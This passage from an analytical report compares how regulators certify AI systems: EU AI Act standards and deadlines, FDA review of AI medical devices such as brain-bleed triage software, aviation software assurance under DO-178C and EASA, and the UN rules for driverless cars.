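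VDE, a German standards and testing organisation, explains that a certified system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. Changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial. The maker of the scan software could therefore describe in advance how it will retrain the model each year, and the notified body could assess that plan instead of each new version.

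### What a harmonised standard is worth

A provider doesn't have to follow any standard, but if it follows none, it must work out for itself what the Act means by "appropriate" and "representative" and persuade an assessor or authority that it is right. Following a harmonised standard saves much of this work. In its request for standards under the Act, the European Commission says that a system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the parts of Articles 9 to 15 that the standard covers. An authority can still challenge the system's compliance, but it has to show where the system falls short.

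The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write these standards. The presumption applies only if a standard is cited in the Official Journal. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it reviews each finished standard and cites it only if the review is favourable.

EN 18286:2026 is the first standard to get this far. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission published Implementing Decision 2026/2274 in the Official Journal. The standard covers the provider's quality management system, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* identifies Article 17 as the part of the Act it supports.

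EN 18286 doesn't change much for the hospital, although CEN-CENELEC said in its announcement that the standard "changes everything". A maker that follows it will have useful written procedures for testing its software, recording the results and responding to complaints. But the maker could follow them all and still produce software that misses thin bleeds, which is why the National Research Council put so little weight on process evidence.

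The standards on accuracy, robustness and transparency are still missing. The Commission announced the citation of EN 18286 on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), and no other harmonised standard supported the Act then. CEN-CENELEC expects further standards on risk management, cybersecurity, logging and other subjects. Until these are available, or the Commission issues specifications in their place, makers of toys and emotion-reading software cannot follow standards covering all of Articles 9 to 15, so they cannot use the route that avoids a notified body.

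A future standard on accuracy is more likely to specify how providers should measure and report accuracy than to set a pass mark. It will have to cover software that ranks applicants as well as software that reads brain scans, and no single miss rate could suit both. A shared way of measuring accuracy would still help the hospital, because it could compare different companies' figures.

Under the amendment, a high-risk system automatically meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it meets the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's 2024 law on the security of digital products, and its declaration of conformity under that law covers the Article 15 cybersecurity requirements. There is no equivalent rule for accuracy.

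### Why the dates moved

The duties for high-risk systems were due to take effect while most of the standards did not exist.

| Systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union says it delayed the duties mainly because the standards and official guidance were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise providers and approve notified bodies. Enforcing the duties anyway would have raised compliance costs more than the EU thought justified. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline.

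The delay is defensible because providers would otherwise have spent heavily on guessing what an "appropriate" level of accuracy meant, with no standard to define it and perhaps no assessor to ask. But the people the duties would have protected, such as job applicants, must wait another sixteen months. The new dates are fixed, so if the remaining standards are late again, providers will face the same difficulty in 2027.

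A provider that has sold even one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

A maker that sells its first copy of the scan software in July 2028 can go on selling that version under medical device law alone. If it later learns that the software misses thin bleeds, and the repair needs a significant redesign, the repair will bring the product under the AI Act. This gives makers a reason to avoid significant redesigns. Most would presumably still repair a dangerous fault, but they may be slower to make smaller improvements.

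Device makers may also face fewer duties than the 2024 text sets out. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product laws already protect people as well as the AI Act does. Providers can then disregard the overlapping duties. The Commission may allow this only if the overall level of protection stays the same.

### Providers that certify themselves

Critics of the Act object that most providers certify themselves. The IEC would call this a declaration rather than certification, but the objection still applies. For seven of the eight listed headings, the company that profits from the sale also chooses the accuracy threshold, runs the tests and judges the results. Confirmation bias affects developers who write their own safety cases, and it is likely to affect these providers too.

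The usual reply is that a general law has to focus on process, because the same articles apply to AI that reads brain scans and AI that screens job applications, and no single failure rate would be acceptable for both. On this view, general standards should require every provider to set a target, test against it and disclose the result, while the authorities in each sector decide what the target should be. The EU reasons similarly in the amendment, where it describes the Act as adding requirements for AI-specific risks, such as poor accuracy, to the product laws without duplicating them.

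This is a good reply for sectors with an authority that can set the number. Medical devices have specialist assessors and their own body of law, and aviation regulators have decades of experience in setting failure rates. The reply is weak for hiring, because no European regulator decides how often software may wrongly reject a qualified applicant. Hiring is also one of the uses for which providers assess their own systems, and the sectors with the least outside checking before sale are often the ones where nobody else sets a threshold.

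After the sale, national authorities can demand the technical file, order a system off the market and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, so a company that signs a false declaration risks heavy penalties. But authorities need a reason to investigate. A hospital will eventually learn of a missed bleed, but a rejected applicant will rarely find out that software ranked her too low, or that it does the same to others like her. Enforcement that relies on complaints will therefore find few of these ranking failures. Software that helps officials examine asylum claims also goes through internal control, unless it uses biometrics, and a wrongly deported person may be unable to complain.

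A related criticism concerns who writes the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, pointed out to the Commission that harmonised standards had previously dealt mainly with product safety, and that those for the AI Act would be the first to address fundamental rights explicitly. The European Commission (2025) replied that CEN and CENELEC are private bodies, that it is not responsible for what they write, and that it can only accept or reject a standard once they have drafted it.

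The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports the outcome of an NGO's complaint about how these standards are adopted. On 25 November 2026 the Ombudsman found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission's review of finished standards is meaningful. She also urged the Commission to press the standards bodies to work more openly. Her finding answers the charge that nobody checks the standards, but it doesn't settle whether private committees should interpret a word like "appropriate" when the interpretation affects people's rights. That question is more political than administrative.

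The EU can extend outside assessment without passing a new law. VDE notes that Article 43(6) allows the Commission to require notified bodies for the seven headings that now rely on internal control. The case for using this power looks strongest for asylum and policing, where a wrong decision can be irreversible and the person it harms is unlikely to discover that software played a part. The case would be weaker for a use that already has an active regulator. The EU would need enough qualified notified bodies, and delays in setting them up were one reason it postponed the duties.

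## What medical device regulators require

A specialist regulator could set the failure rate that the AI Act leaves to the maker. The FDA comes close to this for medical devices, because it reviews a maker's test results before sale and can refuse the product. But its written rules for software like the hospital's contain no accuracy figure. The agency judges each application separately, usually by comparing the new device with one already on sale.

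### Three routes to market

American law sorts medical devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) and Class III (high risk). A device's route to market depends on its class and on whether a similar device already exists.

| Route | Which devices | What the maker must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) notification | Mostly moderate-risk devices that resemble one on the market | The device has the same intended use as the older one and is as safe and effective, and any technical differences raise no new kind of safety question |
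| De Novo request | Low- or moderate-risk devices with nothing comparable on the market | General rules, plus any special ones written for this type of device, give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective |
| Premarket approval | High-risk devices | The device is safe and effective in its own right, normally on the evidence of clinical studies |

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for American legislators, puts the number of AI devices authorised since 1995 at about 1,450. Most came through the 510(k) route, which compares a new device with an older one. The weakness of this route is that a new device may match the older one without being good enough. If the older software misses one bleed in eight, new software that does the same can pass, and the comparison gives nobody a reason to require better performance.

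Only a small share of devices go through the De Novo route, but it is important because the FDA uses it to decide what evidence a whole class of later products will need. In February 2018, the FDA created the class for software that triages scans at the request of Viz.ai, whose product ContaCT looks for blocked arteries in the brain (FDA, 2020). Makers of similar software could then use the 510(k) route. In April 2020, the FDA cleared one such product, CuraRad-ICH, which looks for bleeding in the brain (FDA, 2020).

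### The scan software's application

The maker of the hospital's software would probably use the 510(k) route, with a product such as CuraRad-ICH as its comparison device. It first has to decide what to claim the software does, because that claim determines the device's class, which in turn determines the tests it needs.

The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, defines triage software narrowly, as software that alerts chosen clinicians that an urgent scan is waiting. It may not remove any scan from the queue, and ordinary care must remain the default for every patient. It also may not point to a place in the image, so the coloured map described earlier would take the software out of this class and change what the maker has to prove.

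| What the software does | What the maker must test |
|---|---|
| Alerts staff to urgent scans | The software alone, and whether triage works, for example whether clinicians open urgent scans sooner |
| Marks suspicious regions for the radiologist | Whether radiologists perform better with the software |
| Finds and describes bleeds to inform the diagnosis | The software alone, and whether radiologists with the training and experience of its intended users perform better with it |

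Software that decided who gets the clot-dissolving drug would fit none of these classes. Its maker would probably need a De Novo request or full approval, even if the neural network were identical.

For triage software, the test set must contain enough cases from important subgroups for the maker to calculate a result and a margin of error for each. The label must break down the results by relevant factors, such as the characteristics of the lesion and the scanner. This is stricter than Article 13 of the AI Act, whose provision on groups covers only groups of people. An American reviewer who considers thin bleeds important can cite the regulation and ask for a separate result for them.

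The regulation does not set a minimum for any of these figures. Even the 80% threshold that Scaida BrainCT-ICH had to pass does not appear in the rule for its class. The rule also requires evidence that triage works, and suggests measuring how much sooner clinicians review urgent scans. The published summary for Scaida BrainCT-ICH does not include this measurement. The label may include it, so a hospital should ask to see the label before buying the device.

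Subgroup results can change which product a hospital should choose. AuntMinnie's *Harrison.ai wins U.S. FDA clearance for acute infarct triage* describes software that looks for brain tissue damaged by a blocked artery. The software found 89.2% of cases on thin-slice scans and 85.7% on thick-slice scans. A hospital that uses thick-slice scans should plan around the lower figure.

The process does not always take long. The FDA received an application from Harrison.ai for another piece of triage software on 28 November 2025 and cleared it 95 days later, on 3 March 2026. At the time, the company's petition to exempt such software from review was still pending.

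### The draft guidance of 2025

The rules for each class are short, so makers look to FDA guidance for details. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends what an application for an AI device should contain. It covers transparency and performance validation in separate appendices.

The draft is not yet final. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put it on the agency's second-priority list. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finishing it is now a top priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. Even a final version would not be binding, but *AI as health care*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, observes that the agency increasingly expects developers to work this way.

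The appendix on transparency defines it as communicating a device's performance and design to people in a form they can understand and act on. It advises makers to work out what each user needs to know and when, and to provide the information at that point, perhaps in an on-screen warning instead of a manual. It also acknowledges that telling users about a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it, which is important for certification. For example, if the scan software misses half of all thin bleeds, warning radiologists about this doesn't help them tell which unflagged scans contain one.

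The FDA adds that explanations and visualisations can seriously mislead users, so makers should test them too. It is less cautious in recommending transparency on the grounds that suitable information more than doubles people's willingness to use a device. Greater willingness is a benefit only if the device is good, and a well-designed information sheet does harm if it persuades a hospital to trust poor software.

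The appendix on performance validation mostly covers ways an honest maker can fool itself. The maker should write down the study plan and the pass marks before the study begins, and should not let the developers see the test data. Elsewhere the draft advises taking test data from hospitals that did not supply the training data, and suggests that at least three American sites in different regions may be appropriate. The maker should report results separately by sex, age group, race, site, type of equipment and features of the disease. But unless the maker makes a specific claim about a subgroup, the study need not include enough patients from it to support a conclusion about it, so a maker could report thin bleeds separately, as recommended, with only 30 cases.

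Many imaging products first check the quality of a scan and reject those that are too poor to read, which can inflate their measured sensitivity. Suppose the software receives 400 scans with a bleed, rejects 40 as blurred, and finds the bleed in 350 of the remaining 360. Its sensitivity is 97% on the scans it read, but 87.5% if the rejected scans count as misses. The FDA recommends reporting this worst case as well, because rejected scans are often the hard ones.

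The draft also includes an optional sample model card, with headings for the device's users and purpose, its performance and known gaps, its risks, and the data behind it. The FDA filled in the card for an imaginary product that screens heart recordings for "Disease X". The accompanying summary calculates what share of the product's alarms would be right, and every hospital should repeat this calculation for itself. In the example, 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease. With a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 83%, the product finds 168 of them and wrongly flags 136 healthy people, so only 55% of the patients it flags have the disease.

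The same arithmetic applies to Scaida BrainCT-ICH. Bleeds made up 63.9% of the scans in its study, and about 93% of its alarms were right. In the Danish trial described earlier, only about 11% of people with stroke symptoms had a bleed. If the software performed as well on 1,000 such people as it did in the study, it would correctly flag about 95 bleeds, miss 15, and raise about 100 false alarms. Only about half of its alarms would be right, so radiologists would see a much larger share of false alarms even though the software performed no worse.

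The sample card also describes a local trial, in which a hospital runs the product for a month before using it on all its patients. A month may be long enough to find technical faults, but the hospital in our example sees about nine bleeds in that time. If the software caught all nine, the hospital could conclude only that it misses fewer than about 28% of bleeds.

### Approving updates in advance

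A maker that changes a cleared device in a way that could affect its safety usually has to apply again. This requirement works better for a hip implant than for software that its maker could retrain every year. In 2022 Congress therefore authorised predetermined change control plans, in which a maker describes future changes and the FDA approves them along with the device. The agency issued its final guidance on such plans for AI devices in August 2025. According to Carey, it also recommended them to Harrison.ai as a way to get some of what the company had petitioned for.

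A plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol is the most important because it commits the maker to tests and pass marks before anyone knows how the new version will perform. For the scan software, it might look like this:

| What the plan fixes in advance | An invented entry |
|---|---|
| The change | Retrain the model once a year to catch more thin bleeds |
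| Data | New test scans each year, from hospitals that supplied no training scans |
| Retraining | The developers may adjust the model's parameters but not its inputs or its purpose |
| Tests and pass marks | Sensitivity above 90% for thin bleeds and for all others, at the lower end of the margin of error; no more false alarms than the cleared version |
| Release | Hospitals get a month's notice and can return to the old version |

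If a new version fails a test, the maker can't release it under the plan. If the maker wants the device to do something the plan does not cover, such as reading children's scans, the maker must submit a new application.

If the pass mark in a maker's plan lets each version be one percentage point worse than the last, performance could fall five points over five updates even though every update passes. A fixed pass mark, or a comparison with the version that the FDA originally cleared, prevents this. Congress blocked a similar drift between products by requiring a competitor that uses the scan software as its comparison device to compare its own product with the version cleared before any planned updates.

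In June 2026 the FDA added change plans to its rules for a class of software that takes measurements from medical images. The regulation in the eCFR requires makers to document each planned change and how they will test it. The label must state that a plan exists, give a version history with current performance, and explain how users will hear about changes.

### When a clinician can check the reasoning

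Transparency can also determine whether the FDA reviews a product. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that gives recommendations to clinicians from the legal definition of a device. One condition is that the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. To meet this condition, the FDA expects makers to explain in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data it draws on, and how they validated it.

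The FDA widened the exclusion in practice in January 2026. Its 2022 guidance had treated software that gave a single recommendation, rather than a list of options, as a device. The agency no longer intends to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The Congressional Research Service describes the agency's recent approach as somewhat deregulatory.

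This is sensible for software that warns a doctor about a penicillin allergy in the patient's record, because the doctor can check the warning against the record. It works much less well for learned software. The FDA concedes in its draft guidance that users of complex neural networks may be unable to verify a recommendation, even with full information about the network. A maker could formally satisfy the condition by clearly describing its data and methods, and the doctor would still have no way to check the recommendation for a particular patient. Disclosure would then replace the FDA's review of the tests without enabling the doctor to catch errors.

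The scan software can't use the exclusion however transparent it is, because the Act does not extend it to software that analyses medical images.

A sepsis alert made by Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital records software, shows the danger of leaving such products unreviewed. Hundreds of hospitals used Epic's model, which had no FDA authorisation, to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The researchers measured how often the model gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not. Random guessing would achieve 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the researchers found 63%.

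At the alert threshold studied, Epic's sepsis model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. Changing the threshold can reduce missed cases but increase false alarms, or the reverse. It can't improve the model's area under the ROC curve, which was 63% and doesn't depend on the threshold.

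Epic released a revised model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. Later research on the original version suggested that even its better results partly overstated how well it predicted sepsis. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues found that the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when they included predictions from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62% for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have picked up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, and such predictions are of little use to them.

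The FDA's 2022 guidance stated that software that raises an alarm for sepsis is a device. In 2024 the agency authorised one such product, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, through the De Novo route. However, hospitals no longer have the federal list of 31 facts that would have helped them question tools like Epic's.

### What studies of authorised devices found

FDA review does not guarantee that a device has been tested on patients, or that any test results are public. *Not All AI Health Tools with Regulatory Authorization Are Clinically Validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) examined 521 authorised AI devices and found no published clinical validation for 226 of them, or 43%. Makers had validated 144 devices on past patients' data and 148 on patients followed forward in time. Only 22 devices had gone through a randomised trial.

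*Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored the public summaries of 1,012 devices. A summary earned a point for each of 17 facts it reported, such as the source of the training data and the accuracy of the model. The average score was 3.3. Nearly half of the summaries reported no clinical study, and more than half gave no performance figure. Scores rose by only about 0.9 points after the FDA and its British and Canadian counterparts published principles for good practice in 2021.

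Both studies measured what manufacturers and the FDA had published. The FDA also sees unpublished material, so a study that appears to be missing may be confidential. This offers some reassurance about safety, but it doesn't help a hospital compare two products when it can find an accuracy figure for only one. A lack of data may explain some of the gaps in testing, since RSNA told the FDA in 2026 that companies' access to real patient data varies.

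In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices authorised up to November 2024 against the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls involving 60 devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error, a kind of fault that a clinical study might have caught. Most of the recalled devices had not undergone a clinical trial.

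That last finding is weaker evidence than it looks, because most devices that were never recalled also lacked a prospective study. About 72% of the 521 devices in the sample had no published study of this kind, so about 43 of the 60 recalled devices would be expected to lack one even if validation had no effect on recalls.

A higher recall rate among unvalidated devices would be better evidence, but it would not show that the lack of validation caused the recalls. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices and accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Pressure from investors may have led them to launch too early. They may also sell to more hospitals, whose staff then find more faults, or have larger complaints departments. Some AI devices are whole scanners, and a clinical study of the software would not prevent a recall for a faulty part. To separate these explanations, researchers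 would need to compare devices of the same type and age with the same number of users.

The absence of a recall proves even less. A company can recall a product only after somebody notices a fault. Harrison.ai claimed in its petition that radiologists readily notice this kind of software's errors. Carey reports that the FDA rejected this claim because the patient's true condition may not be known until after a misdiagnosis. In breast screening, for example, a doctor often can't tell a correct alarm from a false one without a biopsy. If nobody notices that software misses thin bleeds, it could stay on sale for years without a recall.

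The same problem affects a proposal for generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. By June 2026 the FDA appeared to have authorised no device that uses it. In August the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate such devices. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device is sold and rely more on monitoring afterwards. Four months earlier, the agency had cited the limits of monitoring when it refused to exempt radiology software from review.

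One reason to treat chatbots differently is that they can receive so many different questions that any test before sale could cover only a small part of them. The same variety also makes their errors harder to find after sale. Accepting less testing before sale is easier to defend for a device that drafts exercise plans, where a patient can usually recover from a bad answer, than for one that advises on emergency treatment.

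## What approval requires for aircraft and driverless cars

Aviation regulators publish a maximum failure rate, which the AI Act and the FDA's rules for scan software do not. Each type of failure that would destroy an airliner may happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Software developers must work more carefully the more harm their software could do, but no one has to measure how often the software causes such failures. This approach does not work when the software is a neural network.

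### From a billion hours to a list of duties

Regulators reached the figure by a short calculation. Airliners used to have a serious accident about once in a million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of these. The regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed system failures to cause one such accident in ten million hours. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and shared the allowance equally among them:

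(1 / 1,000,000) × (1 / 10) × (1 / 100) = 1 / 1,000,000,000.

They admit in their guidance that the figure of 100 is arbitrary. But the calculation starts from an accident rate that the public had lived with, so the target reflects the kind of decision about tolerable harm that Levy and Perl want for AI.

Aircraft safety rules allow a failure to be more likely if it would do less harm. Engineers work out the worst effect a software failure could have, and this determines the software's level under DO-178C, the guidance for aircraft software. Each level has its own set of objectives, such as reviewing the requirements or testing the code.

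| Worst effect of a failure | Allowance per flight hour | Software level | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft, many deaths | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 | Every condition, shown to change the result by itself |
| Hazardous: death or serious injury of a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | Every decision, with both outcomes |
| Major: injuries, or a much heavier workload for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | Every statement |
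| Minor: slight extra work or discomfort | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 | No set amount of code |
| None | No limit | E | 0 | Nothing |

Engineers can calculate whether a hardware design stays within its allowed failure rate. If two independent pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. The same calculation doesn't work for software, because two copies of a program will make the same mistake on the same input. Butler and Finelli showed that no one can run a test long enough to observe such low failure rates, either.

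DO-178C therefore sets no failure rate for software. Developers of level A software must show that they wrote down every requirement, traced it to the code, reviewed the result and tested it. For 30 of the 71 objectives, someone other than the author must do the checking. The billion-hour target determines how much of this work developers must do, but no one finds out whether the software meets it.

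The last column of the table concerns coverage, the share of the code that the tests have exercised. Suppose a rule allows reverse thrust only if the left and right landing gear are both compressed, as on the Airbus that overran the runway at Warsaw. A single test with both gears compressed runs every statement, which is enough for level C. Level B also requires a test in which the rule blocks reverse thrust. Level A requires three tests (both gears compressed, only the left, only the right) to show that each gear can change the result. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 such tests (11 for ten conditions), while trying every combination would take 2ⁿ (1,024 for ten conditions).

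Coverage is useful because the tests come from the written requirements. If they never run some of the code, either a test is missing or the code does something that nobody asked for. But coverage can't reveal a bad requirement, so the Warsaw rule would have passed all three tests.

### Why coverage fails for neural networks

A single test can give a neural network a perfect coverage score, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, of the aerospace companies Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. A network multiplies and adds in the same order whatever picture it receives, so every input exercises every neuron to some degree. It has no separate code for runways and for motorways that look like runways. A tester could therefore report 100% coverage after showing the network one blank picture and no runways.

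Reviewers also lose the usual sign of unwanted code, which is code that the tests never exercise. If a neural network has learned to treat any long grey strip as a runway, that error is spread over the same parameters as its useful functions, so no part of the program is left unexercised.

Bezzecchi and colleagues also point out that developers train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a small one in the aircraft. The conversion can slightly change the network's outputs, so good results from the laboratory may not hold for the version that flies.

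### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded with what it calls learning assurance. Applicants still follow the usual process for the surrounding system, but for the network itself they have to show that they found and corrected errors in the learning. In outline, an applicant does the following:

1. Define the operating conditions, such as the weather, light and types of runway.
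2. Collect data that represent those conditions, and check that the data are complete and the labels correct.
3. Record the training, so that an auditor can trace each version of the model to its data and settings.
4. Test the model on separate data, and calculate how much worse it might do on inputs it has never met.
5. Convert the model for the aircraft's computer, and show that the conversion has not made it worse.
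6. Record what the system does in service, for monitoring and for accident investigations.

Most of these steps produce process evidence. The fourth produces test evidence, but a few thousand runway pictures are far too few to show that the error rate is even close to the maximum rate allowed for a hazardous failure.

EASA therefore limits what a network may do. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it won't at first accept learned components at level A or B, because the industry has little experience with them and no accepted way to assure them. An applicant also can't argue for a lower level just because the network is a small part of a large system.

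EASA's limit is well placed because it falls roughly where direct testing stops being feasible. The allowance for a major failure is one in 100,000 hours, and to show that rate an applicant would need about 300,000 representative hours without one. A hundred copies of the system running continuously could do that in about four months. For a hazardous failure, the same hundred copies would need 30 million hours, which would take about 34 years.

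On aviation's scale, a failure of the hospital's software that kills one patient would count as hazardous. Software that decided who gets the clot-dissolving drug would therefore be at level B, and EASA's limits would rule out using a neural network for that decision. Software that only reorders the queue would probably be at a lower level, provided that radiologists actually read every scan.

EASA also requires two kinds of explanation: one that lets engineers and auditors find the cause of an error, and one that lets pilots understand an output well enough to use it. Where nobody can fully follow the model's reasoning, the applicant must add other safety measures. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention heatmaps as one possible kind of explanation. Such maps did badly in Arun and colleagues' tests on chest X-rays, so an applicant should have to show that its heatmaps are faithful to the model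 before relying on them.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter rule than EASA's. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it calls systems unsuitable if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Taken literally, this would exclude nearly every neural network, including one that only suggests a cruising altitude. EASA's approach seems better to me because it bases the amount of explanation required on what happens if the output is wrong.

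### Levels of authority

DO-178C grades software by the harm it could do. EASA adds a second scale for how much authority an AI system has. The scale below comes from EASA's (2026) summary for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. The hospital examples are invented.

| EASA level | What the system does | Equivalent at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers or analyses information, with no link to a decision | Sorts old scans for research |
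| 1, assistance | Supports a person's analysis or decision | Flags a scan for the radiologist |
| 2, teaming | Decides or acts by itself under human oversight | Orders the drug while a doctor watches and can cancel |
| 3, advanced automation | Operates with little or no human intervention | Orders the drug with no doctor involved |

Level 3 has two parts. At 3A a person can still override the system, and at 3B nobody can.

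An applicant needs both scales because they measure different things. A level 1 assistant can be dangerous if the crew follows its advice without checking it, while a level 3 system that adjusts the cabin lights can do little harm.

In November 2025 EASA proposed turning much of this into formal specifications. The proposal, NPA 2025-07, responds to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which apply to aircraft only through aviation law.

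EASA told Halldale that the proposal deliberately limits how critical an AI system may be at first and forbids safety-related systems from learning in service. Developers may still retrain a model on the ground and release the new version through a documented change process. The ban on learning in service is easy to defend because a model that keeps learning would no longer match the version that was tested.

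The proposal is a generic framework and does not yet specify exactly what an aircraft maker or an air traffic service must do. In an announcement reprinted by Avionics and Testing Innovations, EASA said a second proposal would add the framework to the rules for each part of aviation in 2026. EASA's summary for the September conference lists the first proposal but not a second. For now, applicants agree on special conditions with EASA for each project.

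EASA has moved faster on guidance, releasing a draft of the third issue of its AI concept paper in June 2026 and taking comments until 12 August. Earlier issues dealt with levels 1 and 2. According to EASA (2026), the new draft covers level 3, including operations where the human user is remote or absent. It also adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Such systems will be harder to assure than those trained on labelled examples, because there is often no list of right answers to test them against.

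Level 3 approvals may still be far off, despite the published guidance. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve anything at level 2 or 3A before 2035, and expects to approve level 3B only in 2050. This is his reading of EASA's plans, and dates so far ahead are unreliable in a field that changes every few months.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started with individual projects and is leaving general standards until later. For each project, it agrees with the applicant on what evidence would be enough. One of its first cases was a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots, replacing a slower conventional algorithm. The software is at level D because a wrong answer would do little harm. Collins gave the FAA test results and descriptions of the network, its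 operating conditions and its training data, and the two agreed on a way to show compliance.

This was a sensible first case, but it doesn't address the hardest problem. Testers can presumably compare the network's output with the old algorithm's for as many flights as they like, but no older program can supply the right answer for a brain scan or a runway seen through fog.

### The UN rules for driverless cars

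Aviation regulators keep neural networks out of the functions where failure would be most dangerous, but robotaxis already use them to drive passengers through cities. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle regulations adopted two instruments that set international rules for driverless cars. The instruments share a technical basis, but two were needed because countries belong to different treaties.

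| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 agreement | 1998 agreement |
| Members include | EU countries, Japan, South Korea | United States, China, Canada |
| Legal effect | Binding on countries that apply it | A template that each country may adopt in full, in part or not at all |
| Who reviews the safety case | A government approval authority, before sale | An assessor, depending on national law |

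Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. A treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives member countries six months to object, and the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News had expected it to take effect in about a month.

Both instruments cover systems that do all the driving within stated operating conditions, even if a person must sometimes take over. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) and Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, both by law firms, describe what the drafts required of a manufacturer:

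- **Safety management.** The company needs procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the life of the system, and auditors from inside and outside check them.
- **A safety case.** The company must argue, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk.
- **Three kinds of test.** It must test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that its simulations are credible.
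- **Recording.** Each car must store data about what the driving system did, in a standard format that investigators can retrieve.
- **Reporting in service.** The company must monitor its cars after sale, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authorities.

The authority can ask for demonstrations, further audits or more tests if the safety case does not convince it.

### Rules without a pass mark

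According to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained to the UN forum in March 2026 that these rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Sidley likewise found no quantitative performance requirements in the draft. The rules require the system to avoid causing a collision and to drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", but they give no crash rate that would show this.

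A safety case lets the authority focus on the risks of a particular vehicle and makes the manufacturer explain why its tests are enough. A fixed test can cover only a few situations, and a company that knows them can train its system to handle them. Volkswagen's cars passed a published emissions test for years while exceeding the limits on the road. A lorry on a desert motorway and a taxi in central Tokyo need different tests, and a rule written around today's sensors would soon be out of date. Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick (2026) praised the rules for favouring no technology or use.

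Car makers raise the best objections. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most companies selling cars in the United States, supported adopting the global regulation but told the American government that nobody can yet measure the performance of the competent and careful driver. The draft does not define that performance or how a company would prove that its system matches it. The Alliance added that rules about a company's processes set no minimum level of safety, because the result depends on the judgement of whoever carries them out, and that outside review has the same problem.

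The companies have an interest in lighter rules, and some of their complaints reflect it. They also object that the rules on simulation cover even the qualifications of individual staff. But that objection is consistent with their complaint that the draft is vague, because it gives detail about how a company works but not about how safe its cars must be. The National Research Council made much the same criticism of software standards in 2007.

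Whether a driverless car counts as safe enough can depend on which drivers it is compared with. Suppose ordinary drivers in a city have four injury crashes per million miles, and sober, attentive drivers have two. A driverless car with three would be safer than the average driver but less safe than a careful one. A proposal for the official guidance would let each company explain how it defines a careful driver, without presuming that any method is better than another. One company could therefore choose a benchmark that its car meets, while a rival with a safer car struggles to meet the stricter benchmark it chose.

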